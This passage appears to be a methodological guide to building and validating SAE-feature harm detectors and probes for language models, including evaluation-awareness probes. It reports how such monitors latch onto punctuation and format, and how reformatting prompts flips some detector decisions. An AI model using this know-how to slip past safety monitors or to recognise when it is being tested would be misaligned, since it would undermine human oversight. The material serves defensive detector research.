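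The table also shows how misleading the original data can be. Suppose 90% of the harmful prompts in the developer's collection end in a full stop, and 20% of the harmless ones do. The feature's average would then be 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5 on the harmful prompts and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 on the harmless ones. The difference of 3.9 comes mostly from the punctuation, even though it looks like a strong response to harm.

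To measure how precise the estimates are, the developer should calculate the three quantities for each set of four prompts and then average them across sets. If the interaction varies between sets with a standard deviation of 3, its standard error over 100 sets is 0.3, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 2.6. The sets should cover many topics. Repeating the calculation with the share of prompts above the detector's threshold is also worthwhile, because a difference in averages may not change any decisions.

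The same layout works for a whole detector, with the share of flagged prompts in each cell. The results of Wang, Wei and colleagues for Llama 3.1 8B and AdvBench fill three of the four cells:

| | Original phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful content** | Nearly all flagged | Not tested |
| **Harmless content** | 79% flagged | 4% flagged |

Changing the phrasing of harmless prompts lowered the share flagged by 75 points. Changing the content from harmful to harmless, with the original phrasing kept, lowered it by only about 20. The missing cell, for reworded harmful prompts, would show whether the probe can recognize harm without the familiar phrasing. If the probe flagged 95% of those prompts, content would account for 91 points in the right-hand column, and the probe would react to either cue. If it flagged 10%, content would account for 6 points, and the probe would depend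 almost entirely on phrasing. The poor results on new datasets make the second outcome more likely, but those datasets differ in topic as well as phrasing.

### What ablation adds

Ablation means setting a feature to zero and measuring what changes. Ablating a feature in the detector's input shows whether the detector depends on it, while ablating it in the model's activations shows whether the model's output does.

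Ablation can show whether a feature that correlates with false alarms causes them. Suppose a detector flags 60% of harmless prompts with a full stop and 5% of those without one. If removing the full-stop feature lowers the 60% to 8%, that feature was causing most of the false alarms. If the rate falls only to 58%, the detector is getting the same cue from other features.

This kind of redundancy is common. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin removed all 14 features that the analysis had identified as dataset shortcuts. The average AUC on unseen datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866, with a gain of 2.8 points on one dataset and a loss of 2.4 on another. Fomin attributes the small change to compensation by other features, and the SAE has 131,072 features, so many others could carry the same information. A small change like this therefore doesn't rule out that the detector relies on form. To test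 that, the developer would have to remove whole groups of related features or return to the two-by-two test, which measures reliance on the mark however many features carry it.

Redundancy also occurs inside the model. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is the name that appears once. Munigety found SAE features that each fired strongly when a particular name was the answer, and measured the model's preference for the correct name as the difference between the two names' logits, the scores from which the model computes probabilities. Removing one feature reduced this difference by about 0.7, from a baseline of 3.8, and had almost no effect on prompts with other answers. Each feature contributed to the answer, but none was necessary, because the model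 still chose correctly on 98% of prompts after Munigety removed 15 such features at once.

The features that looked most specific were not the most influential. Among ten features, the correlation between selectivity and the effect of removing a feature was −0.56. With so small a sample, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 9% of the time, so the result is better read as a lack of evidence that selectivity predicts influence. Munigety also reworded the sentences and found that the features still fired almost as strongly, but the average effect of removing them fell by about half, from 0.89 to 0.42. A feature can remain a good detector in new wording while its effect on the model changes, so a developer has to test detection and effect separately.

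Neither kind of ablation shows what a feature represents. If the harmful and harmless test prompts differ in punctuation, removing a punctuation feature will lower the detector's accuracy, just as removing a harm feature would. Strengthening a feature doesn't show what it represents either, since strengthening start-of-sequence features made a model refuse more jailbreaks. When Ma and colleagues amplified one of their top reasoning features well beyond its normal range, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%. The drop shows that the intervention disrupted the model, but it is as consistent with a feature for the word "wait" as with one for reasoning.

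## Controlling the confound and checking the detector

Once tests show that a detector relies on form, the developer can change the training data, adjust for form statistically, or remove the features that carry the cue. Changing the data comes first because it affects every feature that carries the cue, including those the developer hasn't found. Adjustment works only for properties of form the developer has measured, and removal works only if the developer finds nearly all the features involved.

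| Remedy | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Normalize formatting | Rules that also run in deployment | Any real information in the formatting |
| Match the classes | Harmful and harmless texts that overlap in form | Texts without a match |
| Fill every combination of form and label | New or rewritten texts | Writing time and a second check of the labels |
| Adjust statistically | Some texts of both classes in every form | Precision |
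| Remove features | A nearly complete list of features that carry the cue | Any real information in those features |

### Changing the data

The easiest change is to normalize the formatting by giving every text the same spacing, quotation marks and final punctuation before the model processes it. This nearly doubled the average score of Voznyuk and Grabovoy's RoBERTa detectors on new datasets. The same rules have to be applied in deployment, or the detector's inputs will contain formatting that was absent from its training data. Normalization can also delete useful information. Removing a final full stop usually loses little, but replacing every number with a placeholder would make a question about ninety tablets identical to a question about two tablets.

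Formatting rules can't remove a difference in length between classes, but a developer can match the classes by length. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) matched benchmark questions with ordinary chat prompts this way. The median benchmark question was 248 characters long and the median chat prompt 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of chat prompts for each bin. This left 1,076 prompts in each class, with nearly the same distribution of lengths.

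Matching the two classes means discarding texts. Suppose 90 of 100 harmful texts end in a full stop, but only 20 of 100 harmless ones do. The developer can keep 20 texts with a full stop and 10 without from each class, which is 60 of the original 200. Matching on several properties at once discards more, because each combination of properties needs texts from both classes. Five length bands, two kinds of ending and the presence or absence of digits make 20 combinations.

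If the classes hardly overlap, the developer has to write or rewrite texts to fill the missing combinations. Devbunova's main experiment tests this remedy. Its target is evaluation awareness rather than harm, but the confound has the same structure, because test prompts usually have a benchmark format and real requests usually don't. Devbunova therefore collected all four combinations:

| | Benchmark format | Casual format |
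|---|---|---|
| **Test** | Questions from three benchmarks of knowledge, science and mathematics | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues |
| **Real use** | ShareGPT prompts that the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote as benchmark questions | Prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

Devbunova trained linear probes on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some probes were trained only on the usual contrast between benchmark tests and casual real requests. Others were trained on all four groups, so each format occurred with both labels. The next table gives the share of prompts that the layer-24 probes classified as tests.

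| Training data | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | Real use, casual format | Real use, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The probe trained on the usual contrast had learned the format. It classified nearly all the reformatted real requests as tests and failed to detect any of the casual tests. Training on all four groups removed most of these errors, and the results at other layers were similar. Casual requests rewritten in an academic tone, without the benchmark structure, were almost never classified as tests, so formality was not the cue.

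When DeepSeek-V3 turned a request into a multiple-choice question, it sometimes filled in an answer. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe classed only 55% to 70% of the rewritten requests as tests, compared with 94% to 95% afterwards. Errors introduced by rewriting can therefore hide a detector's reliance on form, and a developer should check for them before trusting the rewritten texts.

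Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four groups learned the underlying concept, but the experiment doesn't establish this. That probe had training examples from every group it was tested on, while the other probe had no training examples from two of them. A prompt's source also still revealed its label, since all the real requests came from ShareGPT and none of the tests did. Neither probe classed any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, although these are benchmarks too. The probe trained on all four groups may therefore have learned to recognize ShareGPT requests, or something else narrower than evaluation awareness.

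For a harm detector, each combination of form and label should include texts from at least two sources, so that the developer can hold one source out. If a language model rewrites any of the texts, it should rewrite some from every combination, and someone has to recheck the labels afterward.

### Adjusting for form

When both classes already occur in every form, though in unequal numbers, the developer can adjust for form without new texts. One way is to add measurements of form to the regression that combines the features:

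log-odds of harm = b + Σ wⱼvⱼ + Σ uₖzₖ

Here vⱼ is the pooled value of feature j, and zₖ is a property of the text's form, such as its length or whether it ends in a full stop. Each weight wⱼ then reflects how well the feature predicts harm among texts of the same form. The sparsity penalty should not apply to the weights uₖ, because it would shrink them and the feature weights would again pick up the effect of form. When the detector runs, it should use the same fixed values of z for every text. Otherwise the punctuation itself would raise or lower the score.

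This adjustment depends on how well z measures the cue. If z records the final character but a feature responds to full stops anywhere in the text, part of the cue will remain in that feature's weight.

Reweighting changes how much each text counts, so that form no longer predicts the label. The calculation below uses the 200 texts from the matching example and the invented feature from the two-by-two test, and gives each of the four groups a total weight of 50.

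| Group | Texts | Weight per text | Feature's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, full stop | 90 | 0.56 | 6 |
| Harmful, no full stop | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless, full stop | 20 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Harmless, no full stop | 80 | 0.63 | 1 |

Without weights, the difference between the classes is 3.9, as before. With weights, the averages are (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5 and (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, so the difference is 1. This is the same effect of harm as in the two-by-two test, but weighting gives it using only the unbalanced data.

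Weighting reduces precision because a few texts count heavily. The effective number of texts in a class is (Σw)² / Σw², which gives 36 for the harmful class and 64 for the harmless one. Both are still higher than the 30 per class that matching kept.

Scoring features within each form or source follows the same logic. In the example, it also gives an average of 1, but it keeps a separate figure for each form, while reweighting combines them into one.

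All three methods fail when a form occurs in only one class. Suppose every harmful text ends in a full stop, no harmless text does, and the feature averages 6 on harmful texts and 1 on harmless ones. The difference of 5 could come from harm, the full stop, or any mixture of the two. We can't reweight the texts, because there are no harmful texts without a full stop to give a larger weight, or compare classes within a form, because each form contains only one class. A regression will still produce weights, but the penalty will determine how it divides the weight between the full stop and the features.

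Reweighting helps little when exceptions are rare. If only one of the 100 harmful texts lacked a full stop, reweighting would give that text half the total weight of its class, reducing the effective number of harmful texts to about 4.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that nearly all earlier remedies for spurious signals need labeled examples in which the unintended cue predicts the label less well than the intended signal does.

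### Removing features

Marks and colleagues developed SHIFT, a method for data without such examples. They trained a classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to distinguish biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The team found 67 SAE features that contributed to the classifier's decisions, inspected each one, and set to zero the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession.

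On biographies balanced for gender, the classifier's accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. Retraining it on the original biased data, with the 55 features still at zero, raised the accuracy to 93.1%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data. The method succeeded where adjustment would have failed because the team supplied a fact missing from the data, that being a woman does not make someone a nurse.

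*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, describes a simpler solution than removing features, which is to delete pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training texts. This gave an accuracy of 93.7% with a probe on layer 1 and 86.5% with a probe on layer 4, which the original experiment used. Gender was easy to delete because a few words carried most of the gender information. Final punctuation is just as easy to delete, so a developer should try that before editing features.

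The reply also reports the result of removing only 45 of the 55 features, leaving the ten that came from the embedding, the model's initial representation of each token. Overall accuracy was 84%, not far below the original 88.5%. But accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession was 58.5%, compared with 76.0% after removing all 55. Overall accuracy can therefore be high even when a remaining cue causes many errors in one group.

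Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAEs. For each pair of professions, they trained a classifier on data in which gender matched profession perfectly. They did the same for pairs of product categories in Amazon reviews, with positive or negative sentiment as the unwanted cue. A second probe, trained to predict the cue, identified the features that contributed most to it. The team set a fixed number of these features to zero and measured the classifier's accuracy on balanced data:

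score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended label − accuracy before)

A score of 1 means that removal helped as much as training on unbiased data. By this formula, the original SHIFT experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 before retraining.

For most types of SAE, scores fell as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs split a concept into many narrower features, so removing 20 of them leaves more of the concept in place. Removing more features did not generally eliminate the larger SAEs' disadvantage. Scores generally rose with size for the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow features together.

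A harm detector has the same problem if several features track full stops. Suppose three such features each have the value 4 at a full stop and a weight of 0.5, so together they add 6 to the score. Removing one lowers the total to 4. If the developer then retrains on the same confounded data, the weights on the other two can rise to 0.75, which brings the total back to 6. Retraining helped in the SHIFT experiment because the team had already removed nearly all the information about gender.

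A developer can apply the *SAEBench* procedure to punctuation by training a probe to predict whether a text ends in a full stop, ranking the features by their contribution to the probe's prediction, and removing progressively more of them from the detector's input. Measuring the result still requires texts covering all four combinations of harm and punctuation, but far fewer than training requires.

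Removal can also discard real information. The feature in the reweighting example responds mainly to full stops, but it activates more strongly after harmful text, and deleting it would lose that difference. Whether removal does this damage depends partly on how the developer chooses the features. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, removed features from Gemma 2 9B to reduce demographic stereotypes without harming its ability to recognize demographic groups. Choosing features by their effect on the model's output worked for race and gender stereotypes about professions, while choosing them by correlation worked better for bias about education.

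Choosing features by their labels is less promising. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on three tasks where SAE-based classifiers did poorly on data unlike their training data. For each task, they took the eight features with the largest difference in mean activation and had one language model label them. A second language model ranked the features by the relevance of their labels, placing those that seemed spurious lower. They then compared a classifier that used all eight features with classifiers that used only the highest-ranked ones.

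Keeping only the top feature raised the out-of-distribution AUC by 0.024 on recognizing the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 on a language-understanding task. Pruning failed on the third task, recognizing politicians among historical figures. The reported change there is an increase of 0.077, but this appears to be an error for a decrease, because the team concludes that the task needs all eight features. With 300 test examples per task, the standard error of a single AUC is around 0.03, so the two gains are weak evidence that pruning helps.

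The gains were also much smaller than the losses the team was trying to repair. The top "living room" feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French translations. Its label was accurate and its topic was relevant, but it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The lowest-ranked feature, labeled as scientific materials and laboratory equipment, scored 0.65 on the French sentences, slightly higher than the top feature. Pruning can't make a relevant feature respond to the same meaning in a new form.

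### Setting the threshold on ordinary traffic

After applying a remedy, the developer has to set the detector's threshold again, because its scores will have changed. A balanced test set is unsuitable for this because a smaller share of flags will be correct when harmful prompts are rarer. The Gemma 3 4B probe in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, whose threshold was set for no more than 5% false alarms, flagged 7.3% of the harmless test prompts and 76.7% of the harmful ones. By the PPV formula, only about 1% of its flags would be correct if one prompt in 1,000 were harmful.

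Running the detector on ordinary traffic, even without labels, shows how many texts a threshold will flag. Suppose a service receives a million texts a day and its reviewers can read 2,000. The threshold should be the score that 0.2% of the traffic exceeds. If 1,000 of the million texts are harmful and the detector catches 600 of them, the PPV is 30%. The reviewers can measure the PPV from the flagged texts, but measuring how many harmful texts the detector misses requires known harmful texts or a search through the unflagged traffic.

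*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), on monitors for AI agents, gives the smallest number of harmless examples that can support a promise about false alarms. If the threshold is the highest score among n independent harmless texts, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds α is at most (1 − α)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this has to be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

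A limit of 5% requires 59 texts, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. Near-copies of the same text don't count separately. Meeting the limit doesn't show how much harm the detector catches.

If 0.1% of the texts in traffic are harmful, a random sample of 2,995 will contain about three harmful ones. They are likely to have some of the highest scores, so leaving them in would make the threshold too high. Someone should read the highest-scoring texts and remove any harmful ones before setting the threshold.

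### Holding out whole sources

The next check is to leave out one source, rebuild the detector from scratch, and test it on that source. The developer must repeat feature selection and layer choice as well as training, because any step that uses texts from the left-out source can adapt the detector to them. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes that were 15 to 99 percentage points less accurate on other sources than on held-out prompts from their training datasets.

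A source with only one class can't provide an AUC, but it can still provide one of the detector's two error rates at its fixed threshold. A harmful source gives the rate of missed harm, and a harmless source gives the rate of false alarms.

Changes in the detector's weights can help explain a failure. *When Benchmarks Lie* distinguishes two kinds of shortcut among the features whose weights shrink sharply or change sign when the detector is trained without a particular dataset. Some identify a dataset, such as features for the Enron collection's email formatting. Others fire in many datasets, on both harmful and harmless texts, and predict the label only because of which datasets the developer combined.

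These two kinds of shortcut need different fixes. Normalizing the email formatting or removing the feature may deal with the Enron cue. A feature that fires across many datasets may represent something real, so adding the missing combinations of content and label is better than deleting the feature.

If a detector fails on a held-out source and the developer keeps changing it until it passes, that source has become part of the development data. At least one source should therefore stay unused until the final test.

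### Testing the detector on reformatted prompts

A detector can do well on new sources and still change its decision when someone adds a comma. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* tests this directly. Mei and Ma trained linear probes on SAE features from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B and fixed the weights and thresholds using unaltered prompts. They then changed the 300 test prompts in six ways that preserved the original request, producing up to 15 versions of each prompt per type of change. On the unaltered prompts, the AUC was 0.941 for Gemma and 0.919 for Llama.

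| Change to the prompt | Gemma: decisions changed | Gemma: AUC | Llama: decisions changed | Llama: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text before it | 6.1% | 0.928 | 7.5% | 0.923 |
| A competing task before it | 5.6% | 0.935 | 9.5% | 0.906 |
| An instruction such as "Restate and answer" | 6.6% | 0.926 | 7.8% | 0.915 |
| A format wrapper such as "Prompt:" | 8.0% | 0.935 | 6.9% | 0.915 |
| Extra punctuation | 4.2% | 0.933 | 7.1% | 0.907 |
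| Replacement of unimportant words | 4.6% | 0.938 | 5.5% | 0.919 |

The AUC stayed above 0.90 throughout, but between 4.2% and 9.5% of the decisions changed. With the format wrapper, Gemma's AUC fell by only 0.006, while one decision in twelve changed. If a new format raises every score equally, the AUC stays the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Something like this happened with Gemma, where added context and wrappers moved the scores of both harmful and harmless prompts toward "harmful", compared with small edits to punctuation or words.

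Mei and Ma also looked for the features responsible. For each prompt and type of change, they selected up to 20 features that changed strongly and in the same direction in at least four of five altered versions. Restoring these features to their original values in the probe's input reversed about 72% of its errors on other altered versions. The selected features differ from prompt to prompt, so they aren't a fixed list to delete. But any punctuation features that are selected repeatedly are good candidates for closer examination.

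The six changes test stability in general, so a developer should also add changes that target the differences found in the training data. If the harmful examples usually ended in a full stop, for example, the developer should add one to harmless prompts and remove it from harmful ones. The results should separate new false alarms from new misses, since the two can cancel out in the overall accuracy. If the detector strips final punctuation before processing a text, adding or removing a full stop should not alter any decisions, and any that changes points to a bug.

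### What a report on a detector should state

- The sources of the harmful and harmless texts, the number from each, and the differences in form before and after any changes to the data
- The AUC of a classifier that uses only surface counts, and that of a linear probe trained on the same texts
- The model, layer, SAE and pooling rule, including any tokens that pooling ignores
- The number of candidate features, the selection method, and the reason for removing any feature
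- The threshold, the traffic used to set it, the expected prevalence, and the resulting PPV
- The misses and false alarms on each held-out source at that threshold, with confidence intervals
- The share of decisions that change under each kind of reformatting, with new false alarms and new misses listed separately
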